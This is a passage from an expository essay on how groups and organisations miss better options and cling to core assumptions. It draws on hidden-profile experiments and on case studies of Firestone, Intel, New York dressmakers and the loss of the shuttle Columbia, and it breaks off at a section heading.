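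Participants read the descriptions alone, recorded a preference and handed the papers back. They then met in groups of four to agree on a candidate. In the first condition, everyone had read all 48 facts. In the other two, each person's copy left out six of A's eight good points, though the group's copies together still contained all 48 facts. In the second condition, the copies also left out most of B's bad points, so that most members would start out in favour of B. In the third, half of each group received copies that favoured B and half received copies that favoured C.

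| Condition | What each member read about A | Members preferring A beforehand | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts shared | 8 good points, 4 bad | 67% | 83% of 18 |
| Facts divided, copies favour B | 2 good points, 4 bad | 25% | 24% of 21 |
| Facts divided, copies split between B and C | 2 good points, 4 bad | 21% | 12% of 17 |

The experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information. If the groups had exchanged this information, support for A should have risen sharply in the lower two rows. In the second condition, support for B rose instead, from 61% of members to 75%. Participants could write down more of the winner's good points from memory after the discussion than before it, although most of them had read those points at the start. The third condition did not produce better choices than the second, although Stasser and Titus had expected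 it to, because members who disagree should go through more of the facts.

Of the 47 groups in which one candidate had the most support before discussion, 43 chose that candidate. Seven groups in which the facts were divided among members chose A, but all seven happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the beginning.

These results do not exclude conformity. The groups had to reach agreement, and a student outnumbered three to one may simply have given way.

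### How arithmetic alone can produce the failure

Suppose three people are choosing between options A and B. Option A has six merits, and each member knows two of them that the others don't. Option B has three merits, which all three members know. Each member therefore knows two merits of A and three of B, and prefers B, even though A has more merits in total.

In 1987 Stasser and Titus proposed a simple model of which facts come up in a discussion. Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons (2005), in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, explain it this way: a fact stays out of the discussion only if everyone who knows it fails to mention it. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, and n people know it, the probability that it comes up is

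P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, a fact that all three members know has a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66, of being mentioned, compared with 0.3 for a fact that only one member knows. On average, the group mentions 1.8 merits of A and 2.0 of B, although A has twice as many.

Now suppose the members are fair-minded. Each adds whatever she hears to what she already knows, counts every merit equally, and switches from B to A only if she knows more merits of A than of B. She begins with two merits of A and three of B, so she has to hear at least two of the four merits of A that the others know. She has a 35% chance of doing so, and there is a 32% chance that at least two of the three members end up preferring A. About two-thirds of such groups would vote for the worse option, even though nobody had given in to the others, kept quiet about a doubt or misjudged a fact.

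More thorough discussion helps a great deal. If each member mentioned a known fact with probability 0.6, about 85% of these groups would choose A. Adding members who all know the merits of B makes those merits more likely to come up, but not the facts that only one person knows. In a group of six with p at 0.3, a fact that everyone knows comes up 88% of the time and a fact that one person knows still comes up 30% of the time. In a 1989 experiment that Abele and colleagues describe, groups of six mentioned 70% of the facts that all members had and 21% of those that only one had. This is fairly close to the model, which gives 76% for the shared facts when p is 0.21.

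The order in which facts come up also matters. *A Working ABM Example* describes a computer simulation based on a model that the psychologist James Larson published in 1997. On each turn, every simulated member recalls at random one fact that nobody has mentioned, and one of them speaks. The members have no preference for shared facts and do not know which facts are shared, yet shared facts tend to come up early and unshared ones late. A group that stops as soon as it feels well informed will therefore mostly have heard what it already knew. The simulation shows that this pattern would appear even if people did not favour familiar subjects. They may well also open with such subjects to make the conversation pleasant, which is a common explanation for the pattern.

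### First preferences and other people's preferences

Sharing all the facts would solve the problem only if people then judged them fairly. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested individuals and found that most of those who started with misleading information failed to find the best option even when they later had all the facts, because they rated facts more highly when the facts supported the option they already preferred. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, cite a calculation by Nadira Faulmüller and colleagues that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if their members exchanged every fact.

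So a group can miss the better option even when its members have no wish to agree, and knowing what others prefer can make this more likely. In a 2010 study by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt, which Nicholson and colleagues also report, some participants received invented information about which option their fellow members preferred. Of those participants, 28% found the best option, compared with 61% of those who knew nothing of the others' views. The researchers then ran a related comparison of groups that met face to face. Groups that began by exchanging facts found the best option 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that began by exchanging preferences.

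We cannot tell from these figures whether participants deferred to the others or just paid less attention to the facts once they knew where everyone stood. Either way, groups can easily address the problem by discussing the facts before members state their preferences. Kennedy instead polled his advisers before they had discussed Fulbright's objections.

### The rewards of repeating familiar facts

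People may also have a social reason to discuss what everyone already knows. In *Mutual Enhancement*, Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman (1999) led participants to believe they were choosing a job candidate with a partner in another room, but the partner did not exist and the experimenters controlled the messages. Participants thought the partner was more capable when the messages mostly contained facts they had already seen. The researchers suggest that a listener can confirm a familiar fact and feels reassured that someone else found it worth mentioning. The listener then nods or says something encouraging, and the speaker mentions more familiar facts.

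Later experiments in *A social validation explanation for mutual enhancement* support the claim about confirmation. Pairs of participants rated each other higher for discussing shared facts only when accuracy was important. They gave the lowest ratings when they discussed unshared facts that no outsider had confirmed. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Abele and colleagues, that people are more willing to mention a fact only they know when the group has the files at hand to check it.

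Mojzisch, Kerschreiter and Schulz-Hardt (2014), in *The Consistency Principle in Interpersonal Communication*, found a flaw in the 1999 design. The facts from the imaginary partner were almost evenly balanced between the candidates when most were shared, but tended to contradict the participant's choice when most were unshared. Participants may therefore have been rewarding agreement instead of familiarity. In three new experiments that varied the two separately, people considered facts that supported their own preference more accurate and important, and judged a partner more competent for mentioning them.

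The two accounts have much the same consequence for an organisation, because a fact that undermines a core assumption is usually both unfamiliar and unwelcome. The person who brings it up risks looking less competent, even if nobody tells her to be quiet. This is a much milder form of pressure than the kind Janis described, and it does not depend on how attached members are to the group. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, leaders, experts and others of high status bring up more unshared information because people already think they are capable. A junior employee who is the only one to know something has more reason not to mention it.

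### How like-minded groups look for information

In all these experiments, the group already had the facts it needed. Outside the laboratory, a group also has to decide what to find out. Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues studied this in three experiments published in 2000. Participants first chose an option individually, then selected further information to read as a group. The more members had individually made the same choice, the more strongly the group preferred information that supported that choice. The second experiment produced the same result with managers.

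The third experiment found that unanimous groups favoured supporting evidence more strongly than their members' individual biases would predict. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attributed the difference to higher confidence and commitment, since people who discover that everyone agrees with them become surer that they are right and see less need to check.

Confidence also affects whether a homogeneous group looks for counterarguments. In *Biased information search in homogeneous groups*, Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008) found that moderately confident groups did so when the task called for it, such as when they expected to defend their position. Highly confident groups looked for confirmation whatever task they expected.

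This mechanism explains the link between shared background and the survival of core assumptions better than the sampling model does. When colleagues with the same training agree, they become more confident and search more narrowly for information, so evidence against the assumption may never reach the meeting.

### The size of the effect

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. They found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full set, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions. Nicholson and colleagues report that, in the same meta-analysis, decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of its unshared facts that a group mentioned, but only 0.25 with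 the share of the discussion spent on unshared facts. Mentioning more of the unshared facts therefore seems to matter more than spending more of the discussion on them.

A correlation of 0.56 is large for research of this kind, but some of it may reflect reverse causation, because a group with a member who already favours the best option will hear more of the facts that support it. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A later meta-analysis, *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, covers only nine studies by one team and concerns individuals' decisions, so it does not replace the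 2012 figures.

In the original experiment, a third of the students who had read everything preferred someone other than A, so critics could say that A was not clearly the best candidate. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes addressed this in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by giving each characteristic a stated value and paying participants for choosing the best candidate. Participants agreed much more closely on what made a good candidate, but the groups chose the best one less often than they would have by guessing.

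Several changes to procedure have improved both the exchange of facts and the decision. Nicholson and colleagues list ranking all the options instead of picking one, and telling members who knows about what. Their own method, having groups imagine that their decision had already failed and explain why, had a positive effect in a hiring task. Making groups answerable to an outside audience did not help. In another experiment they cite, groups with a norm of critical thinking did better than groups with a norm of consensus, so a wish to agree can make the problem worse, though the problem can occur without it.

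Teams of AI language models fail in a similar way. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden-profile tasks that a single model could solve if it had all the facts. They divided the facts among several models, which exchanged messages before making a joint decision. *Consilience* (2026), a paper about improving such teams, summarises the results for 15 models. The teams often chose a wrong answer even when their members had enough information between them, and larger models were not reliably better. The models have no colleagues to offend or careers to protect, though they may have learned habits of polite discussion from human writing. Models have improved considerably since these tests, so the failure rates may already be out of date.

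### Do diverse teams decide better?

Hidden-profile experiments test only differences in what team members know, which the experimenter creates by giving them different information. Meta-analyses of working teams also cover differences in age, sex and ethnicity. In 2007, Sujin and Irwin Horwitz found that teams whose members differed in expertise, education or function performed somewhat better, while demographic differences had no reliable relation to performance. A much larger analysis by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues in 2024, based on more than 600 reports, found that demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity all had positive average correlations with performance. All of these correlations were below 0.1, so each kind of diversity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance. The relation was somewhat more positive for complex or creative work.

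These averages are too small to support the claim that a more diverse team will generally make better decisions. They include many teams whose work does not depend on combining different knowledge, and they are weak evidence about the rare occasion when one member knows that the plan rests on a false belief. Demographic difference also doesn't reliably indicate different knowledge. Engineers from four countries who trained at the same school may share every assumption about their field, while two men of the same age who have worked in different industries may share very few. Demographic difference therefore does not ensure the benefit found in the calculation about correlated advisers, where an outsider was valuable only because they made different errors.

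Having members with different knowledge doesn't help either if they don't exchange it. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a crime to solve. When all the members had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. When each member had clues the others lacked, groups in which at least two members knew each other did better. The strangers tended to add up their individual opinions, while the groups with acquaintances pooled their information. Familiarity made it easier to bring up something new, as in some laboratory tests of groupthink.

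Members' initial beliefs seem to matter more than who the members are. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups hardly ever solved the problem if all their members began with the same wrong preference, and that prior disagreement helped.

### From students to executives

Most of these experiments, like the tests of groupthink, used students, who worked from facts written to be of roughly equal weight. The experimenter guarantees that the group holds the answer, which no real committee can know about itself. The experimenter also decides at random who knows what, so whether only one person knows a fact is unrelated to its value. In an organisation the two are often related, because others may have rightly ignored the fact as unimportant.

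Abele and colleagues removed some of these restrictions. They analysed recordings of 25 groups of senior business executives on a leadership course. The executives had to rank four candidates for president of a division of an imaginary company. Each executive first spent an hour alone with a database of about 400 facts and could look up anything in it. The next day they met in groups of four to six.

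The groups mentioned 12.7% of the facts that all their members had looked up, 8.3% of those that some had, and 3.7% of those that only one had. Six groups mentioned nothing that only one member had seen. The bias was present among experienced people who had chosen their own information, but the sampling model did not explain it. The researchers checked how many of 576 other executives on the course had looked up each fact. Once they accounted for this popularity, the number of group members who had seen a fact no longer predicted whether anyone would mention it, only whether the group would return to it afterwards.

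The executives seem to have shared an idea of what matters in hiring a senior manager, and this idea guided both what they read and what they discussed. This is a small example of the second explanation for unrevised assumptions, with a professional habit keeping discussion on shared facts, as random recall does among students. The habit may have been a good one, since after discussion the groups' rankings were closer to an expert panel's than their members' individual rankings had been. But the task had not been designed as a hidden profile, so the facts that everyone looked up may have been enough to rank the candidates well.

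Participants in these experiments chose among candidates that the experimenter had listed, by standards that they mostly shared, so they did not have to question the task itself. A group planning an invasion or a product can pool every fact about the options it is considering and still leave out the right option, because its members share a belief that rules it out.

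## Firestone and Intel: business relationships and a change of course

The managers of Firestone Tire & Rubber, in Akron, Ohio, knew about the radial tyre long before they had to make it for American cars, and the company's European subsidiary was producing radials by the end of the 1950s. Firestone was the world's second-largest tyre maker in 1971, but it handled the change to radials badly, and a Japanese competitor bought it in 1988. The chip maker Intel also lost ground to foreign competitors in its founding business, computer memory, but it left that business in 1985 and prospered in another. People inside both companies saw the trouble coming, so doubters staying silent or facts going unshared would explain little in either case. The two cases are a better test of the idea that organisations keep an assumption to protect their relationships.

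### The radial tyre comes to America

Until the 1970s nearly all American cars ran on bias-ply tyres, whose internal cords run diagonally across the tyre. In a radial tyre they run straight across. Rajan, Volpin and Zingales (2000), in *The Eclipse of the U.S. Tire Industry*, put the life of a bias-ply tyre at about 12,000 miles and that of a radial at 40,000. Radials also grip wet roads better and save petrol. The French company Michelin began selling them in 1948, and by 1970 they made up 97% of the tyres produced in France but only about 2% of those sold in the United States.

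American carmakers were a large part of the reason. Radials needed a different suspension, and the carmakers believed their customers wanted the soft ride of a bias-ply tyre. Goodrich, another Akron company, tried to launch radials in 1965 and failed because the carmakers would not adapt their cars. Firestone opened three new plants during the 1960s. After 1967 it moved, like the other American makers, to the belted bias tyre, a compromise design that lasted about 24,000 miles and needed only cheap changes to existing machinery. In making these investments, the tyre makers assumed that American drivers would go on preferring a soft ride, a belief they had largely adopted from the carmakers, their biggest customers.

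Some of the first people to doubt this assumption were outside the industry. Invention & Technology's *The Radial Revolution* describes how Andy Bush, a buyer for the retailer Sears, noticed in the early 1960s that the French radials on his Mercedes never seemed to wear out. In 1966 Sears agreed to sell Michelin's radials in its shops. Ford announced in 1970 that it would fit radials to some new models, and General Motors followed in 1972.

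Firestone then moved fast. In August 1972 it was about to open a truck-tyre plant near Nashville with lines for making all-steel radials, according to the company newsletter item *Tennessee Plant All-steel radial lines* (1972). Six months later, Firestone News' *Some Steel Fabric To Go* (1973) reported that Firestone was the first American tyre maker to have steel-belted radials approved by a car company. The industry also foresaw the size of the change. In 1972 a trade magazine predicted that radials would have 65% of the new-car market and 30% of the replacement market by 1976, and they ended up with 64% and 29%.

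Firestone's mistake was in how it made the new tyre. Radials needed new machines, finer tolerances and stricter inspection. Firestone had just paid for its belted bias production lines and did not want to scrap them, so it made its main radial, the Firestone 500, on modified versions of the old equipment. In the early 1970s it also spent only 1.5% of sales on research and development, compared with 2.4% at Goodyear, its larger Akron rival.

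In September 1973, a year after production began, Firestone's director of development, Thomas Robertson, wrote to top management that the company was making "an inferior quality radial tire" whose belts would separate at high mileage. According to Time's *But Firestone continued to sell a troubled tire*, the company made and sold nearly 24 million more of them over the next five years at about $50 each, or roughly $1.2 billion in total. Engineers eventually traced the failures to rust in the steel belts, which ordinary cuts in the tread could expose (Invention & Technology, *Getting It Wrong*). Firestone stopped production and recalled the tyre in 1978. The Firestone brand's share of the replacement market fell from 11.8% in 1977 to 9% in 1981.

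Robertson had warned the people who could have stopped production, but Firestone carried on. Stopping in 1973 would have left it without its main radial just as the carmakers were switching to radials, and fear of losing their business is a plausible motive for continuing. Another is the money Firestone had already spent on the old machinery. The published record does not show how much each motive contributed.

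### Active inertia

Donald Sull worked through Firestone's archives and interviewed several of its former leaders. In *The Dynamics of Standing Still*, Sull (1999) argues that the company responded to radial tyres with active inertia, speeding up the activities that had made it successful. Rakocy (2003) summarises Sull's theory and lists four things that help a company while its market is stable but hold it back when the market changes.

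- **Frames** are the assumptions managers use to make sense of their market. Firestone's managers thought of their competitors as American companies and found it hard to see Michelin as a serious threat, though they had watched it succeed in Europe.
- **Processes** are established ways of working. Besides adapting old machinery to make radials, Firestone kept a system for approving investments in which the board rarely discussed what the executive committee recommended. Members of the committee made up most of the board, Raymond Firestone chaired both bodies until 1973, and the first outside director without close ties to the family joined only in 1972.
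- **Relationships** are ties to customers, employees and others. Firestone had a special relationship with Ford, and it kept investing to supply carmakers although profit margins on those sales were only 3% to 5% in 1966, compared with 5% to 8% on replacement tyres.
- **Values** are the beliefs that unite a company's staff. Firestone prized loyalty to its employees and their towns, which made it reluctant to close plants. In 1973 it paid $3 million to ransom a middle manager whom terrorists had kidnapped in Argentina.

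The list is useful for describing a company, but its parts overlap. Firestone's attachment to its old plants could be explained by routine, loyalty or its relationship with the workforce, and the theory doesn't establish which mattered most. The label also depends on the outcome. If American drivers had rejected radials, Firestone's attachment to its plants and customers would probably have looked like patience. Perini, Carneiro and Miller (2024) find that, after decades of research, explanations of strategic inertia in general still lack theoretical integration.

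### An outside chief executive and a sale

By the late 1970s Firestone had too many plants making the old kind of tyre and too little money to improve its other plants. In March 1979 Frank LePage, who ran its North American tyre operations, told the executive committee that he was not spending enough to keep the business healthy and could hardly promise a satisfactory return on what he did spend.

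In December 1979 Firestone signed an employment agreement with John Nevin, former chief executive of the television maker Zenith. Nevin said that Firestone was now "a company of limited resources" and could no longer take part in every kind of tyre business everywhere. By the end of 1980 the company had closed plants in Barberton, Dayton, Los Angeles and Salinas. It later closed plants in Akron, Memphis and Albany. A local planner quoted in City Journal recalls that workers built Akron's last passenger tyre in 1982.

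Nevin had no long history with the people his decisions hurt, which fits the view that relationships had delayed the closures. But cutting back did not make Firestone secure. The company also left several foreign markets and stopped making radial truck tyres in the United States, selling the Tennessee plant to the Japanese company Bridgestone for $52 million. Firestone's vice president for international sales said overseas customers saw the withdrawal from truck tyres as a lack of commitment. Meanwhile, carmakers were starting to build the same models in several countries and wanted suppliers who could follow them.

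Bridgestone made a bid on 16 February 1988, and three weeks later Michelin and the Italian company Pirelli jointly offered $1.8 billion for all of Firestone. According to WardsAuto, Bridgestone closed the deal on 18 March at $2.6 billion, or $80 a share. The stock market had valued Firestone at about $1 billion before the bidding, so its shareholders did very well from the sale.

### Could the delay have been rational?

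Rajan and colleagues argue that the American tyre makers may have acted in their own interest all along. A tyre maker that switched to radials would have to pay for new machinery, while the carmakers would use their bargaining power to keep most of the gain. Because radials lasted longer, the switch would also shrink the replacement market, where tyre makers earned their best profits. Carmakers did not want to redesign cars until they had a reliable supply of radials, but tyre makers did not want to invest until they had a reliable market. Michelin avoided this problem in France because it controlled the carmaker Citroën.

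In a comment published with Rajan and colleagues' study, the economist Robert Porter questions this account. The tyre makers and carmakers were few and had worked together for decades, so he would have expected them to agree on a contract that shared the costs and gains. If he is right, their close ties should have made the change easier, and something else caused the delay.

Keeping old plants open can also make sense. A plant is worth running as long as its sales bring in more than the costs that closing it would save. The money already spent on the building is irrelevant, and closing adds costs such as severance pay. Each company also gains if a competitor closes first, so waiting can be profitable.

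The shipment figures that Rajan and colleagues report give some support to this view. American shipments of non-radial passenger tyres fell by 40% in five years, from about 171 million in 1973 to 102 million in 1978. They fell by another 41% in the next two years, to 60 million, as a slump in car sales coincided with the spread of radials. Firestone's old managers could still sell a great many non-radial tyres in 1978. Nevin took over during the collapse and might have closed the same plants even if he had spent his whole career in Akron. Most of the industry's closures came between 1978 and 1981, at companies with and without new leaders.

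Rajan and colleagues also tested a claim by the economist Michael Jensen, who cited the tyre industry as an example of managers leaving downsizing to others until outsiders take over their companies. They found that takeovers did not make plant closures more likely and that investment rose afterwards, so the industry as a whole was not as slow to downsize as Jensen thought. They still single out Firestone as the best example of a company that failed to rationalise its operations.

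Two facts are harder to explain in purely economic terms. Nevin's predecessor, Richard Riley, owned more than three times as many Firestone shares as Nevin did, so he had more to gain personally from closing plants that were losing money. The five largest tyre makers also invested heavily in radials despite poor expected returns. *Managerial Commitments and Technological Change in the US Tire Industry* (Sull, Tedlow and Rosenbloom, 1997) suggests they did so partly because managers prefer technologies that strengthen their existing commitments. On that reading, loyalty to the carmakers explains Firestone's rush into radials better than its slowness to close plants. Even the rush could have been good business, though, because drivers tended to replace worn tyres with the brand that had come with the car.

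The third fact is that Goodyear did much better. It had the same home city, union and kind of customers as Firestone, so those ties alone cannot explain what happened at Firestone. Charles Pilliod, who became Goodyear's chief executive in 1972, had learned about radials at its European subsidiary. He closed old plants and spent heavily on new ones to convert production to radials. Goodyear was the only large American tyre maker to stay independent. This comparison points towards the second explanation, shared experience, because the decisive difference may have been that Pilliod had worked elsewhere. Firestone had a European subsidiary too, but there is no sign that anyone from it had similar influence in Akron.

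Sull's evidence is better on what Firestone decided than on why. He could follow each proposal through board minutes and investment records from the time, but he held his interviews in 1994 and 1995, when the outcome was already known. One of the people he interviewed was Nevin, who had closed plants and so had some reason to remember his predecessors as sentimental.

### How Intel left the memory business

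Intel was the first company to succeed with dynamic random access memory, or DRAM, a type of chip that holds the data a computer is working on. Intel had historically viewed itself as "the DRAM company", according to Burgelman (1991) in *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*. By the end of the 1970s about a dozen competitors had caught up. Japanese makers then pulled ahead. Their factories were more automated and they controlled production more tightly, so fewer of their chips were defective. Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from more than 80 per cent in 1974 to a few per cent in 1984.

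The standard account of Intel's exit from memory chips is a 1994 study by Robert Burgelman, a professor at Stanford. He found that Intel had been leaving the business for years before its leaders decided to. Early in its history, the company had adopted a rule that production planners should give factory capacity first to the products that earned the highest margin on each wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut. If a wafer of memory chips earned $300 and a wafer of microprocessors earned $900, the next free capacity would go to microprocessors, without anyone having to argue that memory had no future. As Japanese competition drove memory prices down, middle managers following the rule moved more and more capacity to other products. By the time top management chose to leave, only one of Intel's eight factories was making memory chips.

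Intel's leaders changed their beliefs much more slowly. They kept funding research on new generations of memory, and *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) presents the question of whether to leave the memory business as still open at the end of 1984. Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, later recalled two beliefs that people in the company held almost as religion. One was that Intel developed the manufacturing skills it needed for everything else by making memory chips. The other was that its sales staff had to offer customers a full range of products.

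In Grove's account, he was talking in his office in mid-1985 with Gordon Moore, Intel's chief executive and co-founder. Grove asked what a new chief executive would do if the board threw the two of them out. Moore answered that the new chief executive would get Intel out of memory chips. Grove then asked why they shouldn't walk out of the door, come back in and do it themselves.

The question worked because it removed existing relationships from the decision. An imaginary successor would not have founded the memory business or promised its engineers a future. Firestone had to hire a real outsider to get the same effect. In Argyris's terms, the capacity rule was single-loop learning, and the conversation was double-loop learning because it reopened the question of what kind of company Intel was. Intel had also treated damage to its customer relationships as certain without asking the customers,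 and this fear turned out to be wrong. Grove wrote that when the sales staff broke the news, customers were largely unmoved, and one remarked that it had taken Intel a long time.

Leaving was still painful for Intel. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, reports that its earnings fell to one cent a share in 1985, that it lost $173 million in 1986, and that it closed plants and laid off staff. He also says the choice was easier because the microprocessor business was profitable and growing. Firestone had no comparable business, since tyres brought in 83% of its sales in 1975. The contrast between the two companies may therefore owe more to whether each had another strong business than to the courage of its leaders.

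Intel's capacity rule is the part of its experience most useful to other organisations, because it let managers act on evidence against a core assumption without first winning an argument about it. But a rule that favours current margins would also deny capacity to a promising new product that was not yet profitable, and it could not stop Intel's leaders from funding memory research.

Grove's story calls for some caution because he published it in 1996, after microprocessors had made Intel enormously successful. Rumelt names Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, as the person with whom Grove began discussing the exit. Burgelman later taught with Grove at Stanford, though his description of the capacity rule does not depend on the famous conversation. Intel also appears in textbooks because its move to microprocessors succeeded.

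### Close ties among New York clothing firms

The sociologist Brian Uzzi studied makers of better-quality dresses in and around New York to test whether close relationships help or harm a company. Manufacturers in this trade design and sell the clothes, and send much of the sewing and other work to small contractors. *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations* (Uzzi, 1996) combined interviews at 23 firms with trade union records on 484 contractors, 125 of which failed in 1991.

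The people he interviewed distinguished ordinary deals, which were only about price, from "close" or "special" relationships. Close partners trusted one another, shared detailed information and solved problems together. One manufacturer who was moving all his production to Asia told only his close contractors, nine months in advance, despite the risk that they would put less care into his orders. In return, one of them kept up the quality of the work.

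Uzzi could not measure trust in the union records, so he measured how concentrated each contractor's business was by squaring the share of its work that it did for each manufacturer and adding the squares. A contractor that did 40%, 50% and 10% of its work for three manufacturers scored 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.42, and one with a single customer scored 1. After allowing for age, size, location and other differences, he estimated that contractors with the most scattered business had a 27% chance of failing that year, compared with 14% for those with the most concentrated business.

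Contractors were harmed by their partners' close ties, but not by their own at any level. Uzzi calculated the same kind of score for the manufacturers each contractor worked for, and the contractor's risk of failure followed a U-shaped curve as that score rose. By the coefficients he reports, the risk was lowest at a score of about 0.26, close to what a manufacturer gets by dividing its work equally among four contractors. At the top of the range he observed, about 0.56, the odds of failure were roughly three times as high. A contractor had about a 7% chance of failing with everything in its favour, including membership of a group of firms linked by family or friendship, and about a 24% chance with everything against it.

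Uzzi's (1997) explanation is that manufacturers who deal only with a few close partners stop hearing about new methods and new trading partners, which hurts everyone who depends on them. He adds that such networks are also more exposed to outside shocks. The interviews make this plausible, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the curve suggests. Both coefficients behind the curve reach the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test. The records cover less than two years, so healthy firms may have attracted close partners, rather than close partners keeping firms healthy. Large, steady orders could also protect a contractor without any friendship.

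Uzzi did not measure beliefs, so his study cannot show that close ties preserve false assumptions, though it does suggest where to look for that danger. Firestone's dealings with Ford were not obviously harmful in themselves. But in 1970 five American tyre makers supplied virtually all the tyres for new American cars, and the carmakers they supplied were slow to notice what drivers wanted. A tyre maker that listened carefully to these customers would pick up their mistaken ideas about drivers. Ford began to open this closed group of firms when it gave Michelin a contract to supply radials for its 1970 Continental.

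## NASA and the loss of Columbia: how engineers' doubts stayed informal

Firestone's top managers kept making their new tyre after receiving a written warning about it. Many engineers were worried during the last flight of the space shuttle *Columbia*, but the managers in charge received no such warning. *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts. Just under 82 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at about 500 miles an hour. On 1 February, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas got into the wing through the damage. *Columbia* broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

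While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers and contractors made three separate requests for pictures of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces many of the emails, logs and meeting transcripts, so readers can trace each request. Nearly all of them were informal challenges, meaning doubts voiced in conversations or emails that nobody with authority was obliged to answer.

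### How foam became a maintenance matter

The shuttle's design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam. The orbiter, which carried the crew, had heat-resistant tiles and panels that could withstand only trivial impacts. Yet on the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Foam continued to come off on later flights, but the shuttles landed safely and technicians repaired the tiles before the next launch. NASA's managers and engineers gradually came to regard foam as a "turnaround" issue, and their core assumption was that it could add to the time and money needed to prepare the next flight but could not destroy a shuttle.

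In December 1988 debris from a booster rocket left 707 marks on the shuttle *Atlantis* and knocked off a tile. The tile had covered a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later told the board that the heat might have burned through without the plate. Mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera the day after launch, but fourteen years later NASA's managers declined to order any inspection of *Columbia*.

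In October 2002 a piece of foam broke off *Atlantis*'s left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter, and hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts wanted to classify the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to solve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier loss they knew of from this ramp that way, but this time they only commissioned a study. They later postponed its deadline until after *Columbia*'s flight.

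The board believed that the schedule had influenced this decision. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. To meet that date, NASA would have to fly ten missions in less than 16 months.

At a review on 31 October, the manager of the tank project argued that it was safe to keep flying because foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. That record was good evidence about small pieces of foam, which came off on most flights, but much weaker evidence about large ones. NASA then knew of four flights on which the ramp had lost foam. Even if one such loss in four were fatal, the chance of four safe landings would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. NASA's safety office put the chance of no further loss from the ramp at 99%, partly by leaving out three of the four known cases.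 The board later found that the ramp had shed foam on about 10% of flights with adequate pictures.

### The requests for pictures

The photo analysts spotted the strike on 17 January. None of their cameras had a clear view of the impact, so they wanted the military to photograph *Columbia* in orbit. Meanwhile, NASA formed a Debris Assessment Team with Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran much of the shuttle's operation. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, co-led it. The team had no official place in the mission's chain of command, and no manager directed its work.

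| Date | Who raised it, and with whom | Channel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, for pictures | In person | Hale called a Defense Department representative on 22 January |
| 19 January | Rocha asked an engineering manager whether the crew would inspect the wing | Email | Nobody replied |
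| 21 January | Bob White of United Space Alliance asked Lambert Austin, head of shuttle integration, how to get pictures | Telephone | Austin called the Defense Department |
| 21 January | Rocha asked Paul Shack, head of shuttle engineering at Johnson Space Center, for pictures on behalf of the team | Email | Shack replied the next day that the programme was not seeking outside help |
| 22 January | Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, raised the subject with two safety officials | Conversation | One had heard that the strike was within past experience, and the other, NASA's top safety official Bryan O'Connor, deferred to the shuttle managers |
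| 23 January | Barbara Conte and a colleague from mission operations told flight director LeRoy Cain of Rocha's concern | At an unrelated meeting | Cain checked with a colleague and called it "a dead issue" |
| 29 January | Card discussed a military offer of pictures with William Readdy, head of space flight | Conversation | Readdy accepted on condition that it did not interfere with the mission, and nobody took any |

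By the morning of 22 January, calls from Hale and Austin had led the military to start looking for equipment that could photograph Columbia. Austin told Linda Ham about the request. Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, the group of managers responsible for the flight, and she tried to find out who had a "requirement" for pictures. Three managers and a flight director told her they had none, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. At 8:30 that morning a NASA liaison officer cancelled the request, within 90 minutes of NASA making it. A colleague later wrote to thank the military and asked that future requests go through official channels.

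Ham has said she did not know the team wanted pictures. The board found several reasons for her decision. Turning the shuttle to expose the wing would have interrupted the crew's experiments, and managers thought earlier pictures had been poor. Nobody in charge of the flight had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures could be, and nobody tried to find out. According to one person's notes, Ham also said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it".

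This was a second untested assumption, and it made the first one harder to question. After the accident, the board asked NASA what it could have done. NASA concluded that *Atlantis* could have been ready to launch by 10 February if ground crews had worked around the clock, and that *Columbia*'s crew could have survived in orbit until the 15th. NASA judged a rescue feasible, though it would have required discovering the damage early and completing a flawless countdown.

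### Who had to prove what

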